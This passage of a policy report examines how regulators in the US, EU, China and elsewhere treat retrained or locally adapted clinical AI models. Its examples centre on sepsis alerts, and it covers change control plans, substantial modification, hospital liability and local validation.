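| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but weak evidence that it helped. On the thin-slice scans for which Fibresolve is mainly intended, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases and version 1 found 22.

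The margin was generous, because it allowed a true loss of almost ten points, which would have meant missing nearly a quarter of the cases that version 1 found. The team based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, so it reflects uncertainty in the first study more than any judgement about how many missed cases doctors would accept. This did not matter in the end, because the results would also have met a margin of two points.

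Reusing the original patients made the comparison efficient and probably did little harm for a single update. But if IMVARIA tests every future version on the same 300 people, it will gradually learn which changes suit them in particular. The test also provides little evidence about whether the software suits today's patients, since the scans date from 2005 to 2018.

The company built one new version of Fibresolve for everyone, so the update was not a local adaptation. Hospitals could still get different results from it. Forced vital capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, and the old model, version 1, handled their scans. A hospital that seldom records this measurement would therefore mostly be using the old model.

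### How common are these plans?

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Only 43 of 794 did, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Other counts are hard to reconcile. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 out of 168 devices for 2024 alone. Poor records may explain some of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA's public database did not match the agency's own summaries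 for nine of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans. Use seems to be growing, as the FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025. The same review counted 170 devices with plans across all types, including those without AI.

No published count seems to distinguish plans that allow local adaptation from plans for uniform updates. There also seems to be no public record of an authorised sepsis device with a plan for local retraining. The ImmunoScore, for example, is locked. The FDA's clearest example of site-specific retraining is the hypothetical ventilator software.

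### Review once, update often

The main argument for plans is that they save patients and manufacturers the time that repeated review takes. Carvalho and colleagues report 53,315 supplements for 1,678 approved PMA devices, or about 32 each, and say that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. If every improvement means another wait, a manufacturer has a reason to leave a model unchanged even as the patients and equipment it is used with change. The FDA recently refused to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, and the radiology review describes this decision as reaffirming that the agency prefers to manage changes through plans.

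A plan also requires the vendor to set its pass marks before retraining, so the vendor cannot later choose the measure on which its new model happens to look best. A hospital that retrains a model on its own initiative may have no such rule, and its legal position is a separate question.

One objection is that a plan covers only the changes a manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article about similar plans for Europe, says that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. If Epic had had a plan to refit the weights in version 1 of its sepsis model, the plan would not have covered version 2, which had a new type of model, new inputs and a new definition of sepsis. But retraining version 2 at each hospital would have suited a plan well, because every hospital followed much the same steps. The objection therefore applies more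 to new generations of a product than to local retraining.

A manufacturer can ask to change a plan that proves too narrow, but the FDA expects that this will generally require another submission. Writing a good plan also takes a lot of work. In *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025), lawyers warned companies not to underestimate the time. A small vendor may reasonably decide to sell one locked model instead. This might help explain why so few devices have plans, though Dabek and colleagues say the barriers remain unidentified.

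The more serious objection is that hospitals can see little of what the FDA authorised. The agency recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of plans and a modification protocol for 83%. In the radiology review, public documents scored an average of 5 on a scale from 0 to 8. None of these documents described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining.

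These scores rate only what is public, so the full plans may be much better. But a hospital deciding whether to accept a retrained alert needs to know the margin, the reference standard and the number of local patients in the test. If the only detail in the public summary is that the vendor "may retrain the model to improve performance", the hospital has to trust the FDA's judgement of a document it cannot read. Summaries often give little detail about the original evidence too. Li and colleagues found that some describe the testing in a few sentences, and that only about 10% mention a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of using old records.

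Staff may also not know which version they are using. Where Dabek and colleagues found how users would be notified, 70% of manufacturers relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33% used a message in the software. Only about a quarter of all the devices with plans were known to show users a message on screen. A nurse on a night shift is unlikely to check the instructions for a new version number.

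Local adaptation makes this problem worse. When every hospital gets the same update, a doctor who moves between hospitals can at least expect the product to behave the same way. With local versions, such as retrained versions of Epic's model, a score of 30 could warrant action at one hospital but not at another. Site-specific labelling would help only if the relevant part appeared next to the score.

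### What the FDA plans next

The FDA has made AI a guidance priority for its 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, it intends to finish its January 2025 draft guidance on marketing submissions and managing AI devices over their whole life. It also intends to draft guidance on generative AI.

A 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could rerun a benchmark after modifying a generative AI device, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). A fixed benchmark could show whether a local change had damaged the model's general abilities, but not whether the change had helped that hospital's patients. The discussion paper also raises the question of how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical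 AI* reports that the discussion paper does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when a language model has judged which change to make.

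## How do other regulators separate minor from major changes?

Without an authorised plan, a US vendor needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Other regulators use different criteria. Under the EU's AI Act, how a change is classified depends heavily on whether the vendor described it beforehand. China's device regulator looks at whether performance measurably changed, and EU banking supervisors look at the size of the effect.

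Suppose a vendor retrains the invented hospital's sepsis alert on local records. About 3% of the hospital's patients have sepsis. Sensitivity rises from 70% to 80%, and specificity falls from 90% to 85%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 21 | 24 |
| Septic patients missed | 9 | 6 |
| False alerts | 97 | 146 |
| All alerts | 118 | 170 |

The hospital gets about 16 more false alerts for each extra case it catches. If its doctors would accept 19 false alerts per extra case, the retraining is a small improvement, but if they would accept only nine, it makes the alert worse. No regulator's test for a major change determines whether the retraining improves the alert or makes it worse.

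### Changes described in advance

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The provider, usually the company that made the system, must first put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

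If someone later makes a "substantial modification" to a system, the AI Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the definition in Article 3(23) in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

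Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a substantial change, even if the current user keeps using the system. However, changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

That exception may not cover the sepsis retraining. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A vendor that refits a model once, on three years of a hospital's records, makes a more deliberate change. But the vendor probably doesn't need the exception, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes any change the provider planned in the initial assessment.

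If the vendor's original assessment described local retraining and allowed specificity as low as 85%, the retrained alert needs no new assessment. If the assessment set a minimum of 88%, the retraining falls outside the plan, and the vendor has to work out whether it affects compliance.

This is hard to judge. The definition does not require performance to get worse, and Recital 128 sets an even lower bar by including a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. On that wording, almost any unplanned retraining would count. CERRE also draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules. One of its criteria is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. The retrained alert misses fewer septic patients but will probably lead to more unnecessary antibiotics. Whether the overall risk has increased depends on how much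 worse a missed case is than a false alert.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. CERRE suggests that they include performance thresholds where possible, and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. It describes several hard cases involving software that screens job applications. In one, an employer retrains the software on the latest 12 months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings screen. CERRE treats both as unresolved, so it is as unclear in the EU as in the United States whether a cut-off is a user setting or part of the design.

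A test based on prior description also gives vendors a reason to describe changes broadly. CERRE points out that the provider's choice of scope determines who bears the burden of reassessment later. An assessment that covers "periodic retraining on local data" would exempt far more changes than one that names the hospitals, the data and the lowest acceptable specificity. The test therefore protects patients only if the assessor rejects vague descriptions. For many of the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

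When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects unaffected by the modification. For the sepsis alert, the vendor could probably reuse the original evidence on cybersecurity and record-keeping, but would have to produce new evidence on accuracy, including the results for different groups of patients.

### Planned changes that affect other systems

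Even a change that stays within its plan can do harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to determine how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. System D uses system C's output to help allocate beds.

The vendor of system A recalibrates it on more recent data from more patients, under a plan declared in advance, and its risk estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. Suppose an 82-year-old's estimated risk falls from 12% to 8%. System C applies its tighter alarm settings only above 10%, so system C now monitors her less closely, although nobody has changed it. Its vendor tested it with system A's old scores, when patients like her counted as high-risk.

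System A's update, judged alone, is probably not a substantial modification, and systems B, C and D have not changed. The law's definition applies to one system at a time, so it does not require anyone to reassess the combination. A hospital could reduce the danger by requiring each vendor to announce recalibrations to everyone whose software uses its scores.

### When the EU rules begin, and how they fit device law

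The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

High-risk systems already on the market by then will come under the Act only if their designs later change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that starts selling a sepsis alert in 2027 could avoid the new requirements for years by leaving it unchanged. Retraining it locally would bring it under the Act if that counted as a significant design change. This gives vendors a reason not to update older models, even ones whose predictions have drifted as far as EuroSCORE's did.

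A sepsis alert sold in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has its own term, "significant change". *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that one update may be both a significant change under the MDR and a substantial modification under the AI Act, and that either can lead to a new conformity assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that device makers can show compliance with both laws in a single assessment, using the procedure they already follow for the MDR. The product must still meet both sets of requirements.

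The AI Act already exempts changes fixed in advance, but PCCPs like those the FDA authorises are only proposed for the MDR. If the sepsis vendor described local retraining in its original assessment, the retrained alert could be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act but still need one under the MDR. According to the article on the reform, the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell models that never change.

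The Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the MDR in December 2025. It also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Legislators rejected the second proposal in the July 2026 regulation. Instead, according to the regulation's preamble, the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where product law gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules for medical devices.

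The proposal for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) was still under negotiation in late August 2026. The article supports it but recommends that the Commission define what evidence and monitoring a change outside a plan needs, and what should trigger a reassessment. Those rules would matter more than the plans to a vendor that did not foresee local retraining.

### China's test of measured difference

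China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), does not allow a medical AI system to keep learning while in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) explains that a change to the algorithm is normally major and needs a new review. An update from new training data is major only if it produces a statistically significant difference in performance from the last registered version. The manufacturer can handle minor changes through its own quality management system.

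Epic's second sepsis model, which replaced a weighted sum with decision trees, would clearly have been an algorithm change. The retraining at the invented hospital is a data change, so its classification depends on the test results. The table shows the results a standard test would give, assuming that measured performance exactly matched the true figures and that the vendor tested each version on separate patients. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

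| Patients tested per version | Sensitivity (70% to 80%) | Specificity (90% to 85%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 septic, 100 others | p = 0.10 | p = 0.29 | Minor |
| 400 septic, 400 others | p = 0.001 | p = 0.03 | Major |
| 100 septic, 3,200 others | p = 0.10 | p < 0.001 | Major |

The vendor could install the same retrained alert without a review if the test used 200 patients per version, but would have to apply for one if it used 800. In the last row, which has roughly the hospital's mix of patients, the test easily detects the extra false alerts but not the change in missed cases, because so few patients have sepsis.

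That weakness is more worrying when the model gets worse. In the sepsis committee's earlier test of 50 septic patients per version, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% was not statistically significant. China's rule would class that update as minor as long as specificity hardly changed.

Large tests create the opposite problem. With 100,000 non-septic patients per version, a fall in specificity from 90.0% to 89.7% would be statistically significant and so trigger a review. An equally small improvement would too, because the rule as Liu and Yu describe it covers any difference. A manufacturer that wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to run a small test rather than a thorough one.

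The choice of measure matters too. If the vendor compared only AUROCs, it might find no difference between the two versions, even though the hospital would get 44% more alerts.

China's test has two advantages over the EU's. It covers unforeseen retraining without a debate about what the original documents meant. And because it compares the changed model with the last registered version, it limits the build-up of small losses, much as testing against the original version did in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

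The NMPA could stop vendors from choosing small test samples by requiring a large standard test. Liu and Yu describe certified "assessment datasets", which an independent laboratory uses to test products for the same disease and which the manufacturer never sees. These tests are currently voluntary. They would suit local retraining poorly, because a model refitted to one hospital's patients might do worse on a national dataset as a result of fitting that hospital better.

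### Percentage limits in banking

EU banking supervisors use limits on the size of a change's effect. Large banks often use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and those estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. Under Delegated Regulation 529/2014, a bank needs its supervisor's permission for a model change whose effect exceeds set percentages. This effect is mainly a fall in risk-weighted exposures, which are the bank's loans and other claims weighted by their estimated risk. Falls concern supervisors more than rises because a bank can hold less capital if a new model rates the same borrowers as safer.

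A bank can run this test without waiting years to see who defaults, because the test compares the old and new models' totals on current loans. Sample size is hardly an issue either, since the bank can include every loan.

A hospital could similarly require a new review whenever the number of alerts changed by more than 10%. If the vendor ran both versions on last month's patients and found a rise of 44%, the retraining would need a review. Nobody would have to determine which patients had sepsis. This count would also have detected the effect of the X-ray upgrade in Grampian, which changed the AI's recall rate even though the AI stayed the same.

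But a limit on one number protects only against harms that change that number. Suppose another retraining leaves the alerts at 118 per 1,000 patients but reduces the correct ones from 21 to 18. The hospital would then miss 12 of its 30 septic patients instead of 9. In a bank, a new model might underestimate the risk of business loans and overestimate the risk of mortgages by the same amount, leaving the total estimated risk unchanged.

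China's test could easily miss this retraining as well. Sensitivity has fallen from 70% to 60%, but a comparison with 100 septic patients per version would give a p-value of 0.14. Under the AI Act, the outcome would depend on the vendor's plan. This version would fail if the plan required evidence that sensitivity had fallen by no more than five points, but the vendor might release it without a new assessment if the plan merely mentioned local retraining.

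Choosing a different measure can also reverse the result for the original example. That retraining cuts missed cases by a third, so a rule that limited increases in missed cases would allow it. But it also lowers overall accuracy, the share of patients the alert classifies correctly, from 89% to 85%, so a rule based on accuracy might block it. Limiting both missed cases and false alerts would be safer than limiting either alone, though someone still has to set the limits.

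### The international guidance on plans

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, recommends a way of combining these tests. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published on 6 August 2026, covers all medical device software, with or without AI.

A plan under this guidance has much the same three parts as one under the FDA's. As under the AI Act, the manufacturer has to describe changes in advance, but the plan also needs acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful".

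For the sepsis retraining, the plan would have to set limits for both sensitivity and specificity and specify a test large enough to check them. The IMDRF also expects the changed software to keep meeting the performance requirements of the version already authorised. If those included a specificity of at least 88%, the retrained alert would fail, no matter how many more cases it caught. If the vendor thought the gain in sensitivity justified the loss of specificity, it would have to ask the regulator for permission.

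The guidance allows for local adaptations, or "heterogeneous changes", to suit a single hospital or even a single patient. It suggests that a plan explain how the manufacturer will work with local institutions, and it lists better care for underserved patient groups as one possible benefit. It also warns that some countries, which it does not name, may not permit local changes, and that regulators may find plans for site-specific changes hard to review at first.

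The IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider carefully how local and global changes interact. Suppose the hospital is using its own retrained version of the sepsis alert when the vendor releases an improved model to all its customers. Installing the new model as supplied would discard the local weights, and the local threshold might no longer suit the new model's scores. Retraining the new model locally would produce a version that nobody has tested. If the hospital keeps its old version, it misses whatever the update was meant to fix. A plan that covers local retraining should therefore state what happens to each local version when the standard one changes.

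The guidance does not bind national regulators, replace their laws or define which changes a plan may include, and it notes that some regulators may not accept plans at all. Countries also differ on which changes need a review, so a plan written for one may not suit another. A vendor could retrain its alert for a hospital in Boston under an FDA-authorised plan. The same retraining might need a new assessment under the MDR for a hospital in Berlin, and whether it needs one for a hospital in Beijing could depend on a test of statistical significance.

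Regulators agree more on principles. The FDA and the British and Canadian regulators jointly published five guiding principles for these plans in MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), which the IMDRF lists among its references. Australia's regulator has issued its own draft guidance, according to *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a post by the US insurer Medmarc.

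The IMDRF says some countries may allow minor revisions to an authorised plan without a new authorisation. It also suggests that a manufacturer can submit its plan with its first application for a change, after the product is on sale. This may be the better time for local retraining, because the vendor will have seen how its alert performs at several hospitals and can base the limits on those results.

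## Who is responsible when the hospital makes the change itself?

Regulators write most of their rules on model changes with manufacturers in mind, but hospitals can change models too. The hypothetical hospital has three ways to change its sepsis alert. It can send its records to the vendor and get back a refitted model. Its own analyst can run a retraining program that comes with the product, much as Mass General Brigham trained version 2 of Epic's model on its own patients. Or its data team can change the alert without the vendor, for example by feeding the vendor's score into the hospital's own model, which determines when to page a nurse.

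All three could produce the same alerts for the same patients, but different organisations would have to answer for them.

| | Who has the legal duties | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor retrains | The vendor | The vendor, using the hospital's records |
| Hospital runs the vendor's program | Mainly the vendor, if the assessed product includes the program and the hospital follows the instructions | Split: the vendor tested the program, but only the hospital sees how its own version performs |
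| Hospital acts alone | Probably the hospital | The hospital, usually without the vendor's training data or full test results |

The split in the second row can hide failures. The vendor may know that its program worked at ten hospitals and never learn that it made the alert worse at the eleventh. A contract that requires each hospital to send the vendor its test results would help both sides.

### When a US hospital counts as a manufacturer

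If the vendor retrains the alert, the FDA's ordinary rules apply, as does any change control plan. Such plans describe changes the manufacturer makes, so a vendor that expects hospital staff to run the retraining should say so in its plan and specify who checks the result.

A hospital that changes a model without the vendor may take on a manufacturer's duties. Under federal rules, a "remanufacturer" is anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. The FDA's guidance *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) warns that many software changes are likely to count as remanufacturing. Retraining that raises sensitivity from 70% to 80% probably would. A hospital that changes the threshold on the vendor's own settings screen has a better case that it is using the device as supplied.

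Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice are exempt from registering as manufacturers. *Policy for Device Software Functions* (2022), an FDA guidance, applies this exemption to a doctor who writes an app and shares it with colleagues in a group practice. The doctor becomes a manufacturer only by promoting the app to other doctors generally.

It is unclear how far this extends. A doctor adjusting an app for her own patients is very different from a nine-hospital system retraining an alert that scores every patient. In 2000, the FDA also set a precedent for holding hospitals responsible when it decided that those that clean and reuse single-use devices must meet the same requirements as manufacturers.

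Civil liability is a separate matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* warns that local retraining may change who is liable, and that FDA authorisation does not settle questions of negligence. The American Medical Association gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). Other provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). That argument is reasonable when a hospital uses the product as supplied, but much weaker when the hospital has changed it and the maker has never seen the new version.

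### Decision support outside device law

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a device at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets an exclusion that Congress passed in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that software has to meet four criteria. In simplified form:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
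2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance brought software that predicts sepsis or stroke under the agency's oversight, Healthcare Dive reports. The January 2026 revision is looser. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a choice of recommendations. The agency now also tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

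A live sepsis alert probably remains a medical device. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, tells clients to expect oversight of software that issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic. An alert that pages a nurse based on several hundred decision trees arguably does both.

A local change can also bring a tool under device law. Suppose a hospital has a simple points score for infection risk, which doctors read on their morning round with every point explained. That score may well fall outside device law. If the data team then replaces it with a neural network that sends a page whenever the result is high, the hospital has made something that looks like a device, with no vendor to apply for authorisation.

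A hospital can freely retrain software that falls outside device law, but the new version inherits no official assessment because the original never had one. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue that research has to keep up with deployment now that the FDA has relaxed key requirements. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects care.

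### What record vendors disclose

Hospitals have also had information from vendors under HTI-1, a 2024 federal health IT rule. It made vendors of certified electronic records disclose 31 "source attributes" of the predictive models they supply, including a model's inputs, the uses its developer warns against, its results on outside data and its update schedule. UC San Diego Health's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that these disclosures helped staff there screen models, and asks for basic transparency requirements for AI companies more widely.

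In December 2025 the office that wrote the rule proposed dropping these disclosures to reduce the burden on developers. That would hurt hospitals that want to retrain a model, because they need to know what data the vendor trained on to tell whether their own patients differ. Even full disclosure has limits, because once a hospital refits the weights, someone there has to write new performance figures.

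### Gottlieb's separate regime

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argued in JAMA Health Forum that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts told RAPS they support the plan.

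There is a good case for a middle category. A hospital that adapts a model for its own patients does not sell it, has the relevant records, and can see the consequences of the change. Requiring the hospital to apply for commercial approval of each new version would mostly stop it from making them.

But a retrained commercial product is a poor match for the category. If Epic designs the model and a university hospital fits the weights, it is debatable whether the hospital "developed" it. The proposal also covers the hospitals that need help least. Mass General Brigham could already test its sepsis model thoroughly, while a small hospital unaffiliated with a university would gain nothing from a framework for academic centres.

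In its 2026 letter *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, UC Health, a system with six academic health centres, asks the US health department for sandboxes, in which organisations try out products under a regulator's supervision. *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* recommends adapting the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory testing, to clinical AI.

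CLIA suits local changes well because a laboratory's duties depend on what it does to the test. A laboratory that runs an FDA-cleared test unchanged has to verify that it can match the manufacturer's stated performance. If it modifies the test, it has to establish the performance itself. For the sepsis alert, the same approach would mean a local check at every hospital and a fuller study at any that retrained the model. Pathologists already think this way. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* describes "homebrew" AI, which a department develops or adapts for itself, as an extension of the department's long practice of preparing its own special stains.

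### How a European hospital becomes the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system as supplied is a "deployer", with fairly light duties such as following the instructions and monitoring the system. Under Article 25, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, the hospital becomes the provider, with all of a provider's obligations, if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, it also becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

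The hospital's responsibilities depend on whether its retraining is a substantial modification. If the vendor planned for local retraining in its original assessment, and the hospital stays within that plan, the vendor should remain the provider. If the hospital goes beyond the plan, Khan and Saeed would count any retraining as a substantial modification if it alters the clinically relevant performance stated in the technical documentation. On that reading, a hospital that raised sensitivity from 70% to 80% on its own initiative would have to put its alert through a new conformity assessment.

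The hospital would also need documents it does not have, such as a description of the data behind the original weights. The first provider has to cooperate closely with the new one and hand over the necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* sets out. But Khan and Saeed warn that a company building on a general-purpose model may have no contractual way to get the documentation from its supplier, particularly one outside the EU, and they advise making it a condition of purchase. A hospital should set the same condition before it buys any model it might later want to retrain.

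### The in-house exemption

Under the European Medical Device Regulation, a health institution may make and use its own devices without a conformity assessment if it meets safety and quality-management standards, does not make them on an industrial scale, and cannot meet its patients' needs with an equivalent product on the market. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* explains that this exemption also covers modifying an existing device.

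For a retrained sepsis alert, the market condition is the difficult one to meet because the vendor's original is on sale. The hospital would have to argue that the original does not work well enough for its patients. This requires testing the original locally, so the exemption gives the hospital a reason to run the comparison missing from the studies of Epic's second version.

A team that built its own software to screen for diabetic eye disease in Spain warns in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* that hospitals should not underestimate the work. The project needed dedicated AI and software developers working closely with clinicians, and it could not avoid regulatory work even for local use.

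The European Commission has proposed relaxing the conditions. A hospital could transfer an in-house device to another institution if this served patients' health, and could keep using it for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* welcomes the help for hospitals but objects that the conditions would barely restrain software:

- Every medical device is supposed to serve patients' health, so that ground for a transfer excludes almost nothing. A developer can also add a feature and say that no equivalent exists.
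- A device could stay in routine use for years without the independent oversight that commercial products get.
- A company could supply software for a hospital to put into service under the hospital's own responsibility, and so reach patients without an assessment of its own.

The last objection is the most serious for retrained models. A vendor could sell hospitals an untrained model with a retraining program, leaving each hospital as the maker of the resulting model. A draft report from the European Parliament would also remove the hospital's duty to publish a declaration about its in-house devices, which would make such arrangements harder to spot.

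### Two safety cases in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the system. Each must keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician.

This division of responsibility resembles the structure of an assurance argument. The vendor argues that the alert is acceptably safe as designed, and the hospital argues that it is acceptably safe in local use, given how staff have mapped the lactate field, where they have set the threshold and who answers the alerts at night. When the hospital moves the threshold, it has to revisit its safety case. If it retrains the model itself, it also takes on the manufacturer's role and should meet the standards for both roles.

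The weakness of the standards is that they prescribe a process but set no minimum sensitivity, and no outside body has to test the alert before the hospital switches it on. A hospital could log "retrained model misses more cases" as a hazard, rate it as unlikely and never measure it. NHS England has been reviewing both standards. The UK has also set up a national commission to support a new rulebook for AI in healthcare, according to *Artificial intelligence in oncology*.

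### What hospitals actually check

Many hospitals do not test the accuracy of their predictive models on their own data. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 national survey. Of the hospitals surveyed, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

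Hospitals were more likely to do this if they built models themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. So the hospitals that depended most on a vendor's assurance were less likely to check it.

A later federal brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), reports higher figures for 2024, with 82% of hospitals that use predictive AI evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the rise may be real, but some could come from differences in the questions. Both surveys also rely on hospitals' own descriptions, so a hospital that looked at 50 septic patients could answer "yes" as truthfully as Mass General Brigham.

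Having an AI committee doesn't guarantee that a hospital keeps track of its models. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics. Some of the others may keep a list by hand, but those with no list can hardly know which models have changed.

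### Recurring local validation

Youssef and colleagues (2023) would make local testing the main form of evidence. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, they propose that every site test a model's reliability before using it and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use. They borrow the idea from software engineering, where teams keep testing a product after its release.

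The record of Epic's first model supports recurring local checks. Its performance varied so much within a single network that a good result at one hospital would have been very weak evidence of how well it worked at the next. Recurring checks also catch changes that nobody at the hospital made, like the X-ray upgrade in Grampian.

Saying that external validation should be "replaced" goes too far, though. It works better as a filter before local testing than as a substitute for it. If a model fails at five outside hospitals, a sixth has good reason not to spend months testing it, and one central study can spare a hundred sites that work.

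Professional opinion has moved towards local checks. An expert interviewed in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* calls local validation "nonnegotiable", citing the Epic model as the reason. A second expert, Bressman, asks what it would mean if regulators licensed AI tools and hospitals credentialed them locally, as happens with doctors. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), it advises hospitals to audit tools regularly for bias, document each one and train staff for their particular roles.

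### Can poorer hospitals do the work?

Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The sepsis studies show that he was too pessimistic about large systems, though his view is closer to the truth for small ones. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI in medicine, points out that good data, computing power and technical expertise are scarcer in the health systems that serve the most disadvantaged patients.

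Mass General Brigham's two small rural hospitals together see about 220 cases of sepsis a year. If the sepsis alert caught 80% of them, a yearly check would measure its sensitivity to within about five percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious failure. Reviewing those charts would take less than 40 hours at ten minutes each. It is harder to find someone who can extract the scores, choose a definition of sepsis and notice if the alert has been firing after antibiotics were already started.

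A strict duty to validate recalibrated models could make poorer hospitals give up useful tools. Without that duty, their patients get untested versions. Which outcome is worse depends on whether the tool works, and the hospital doesn't know that without testing it.

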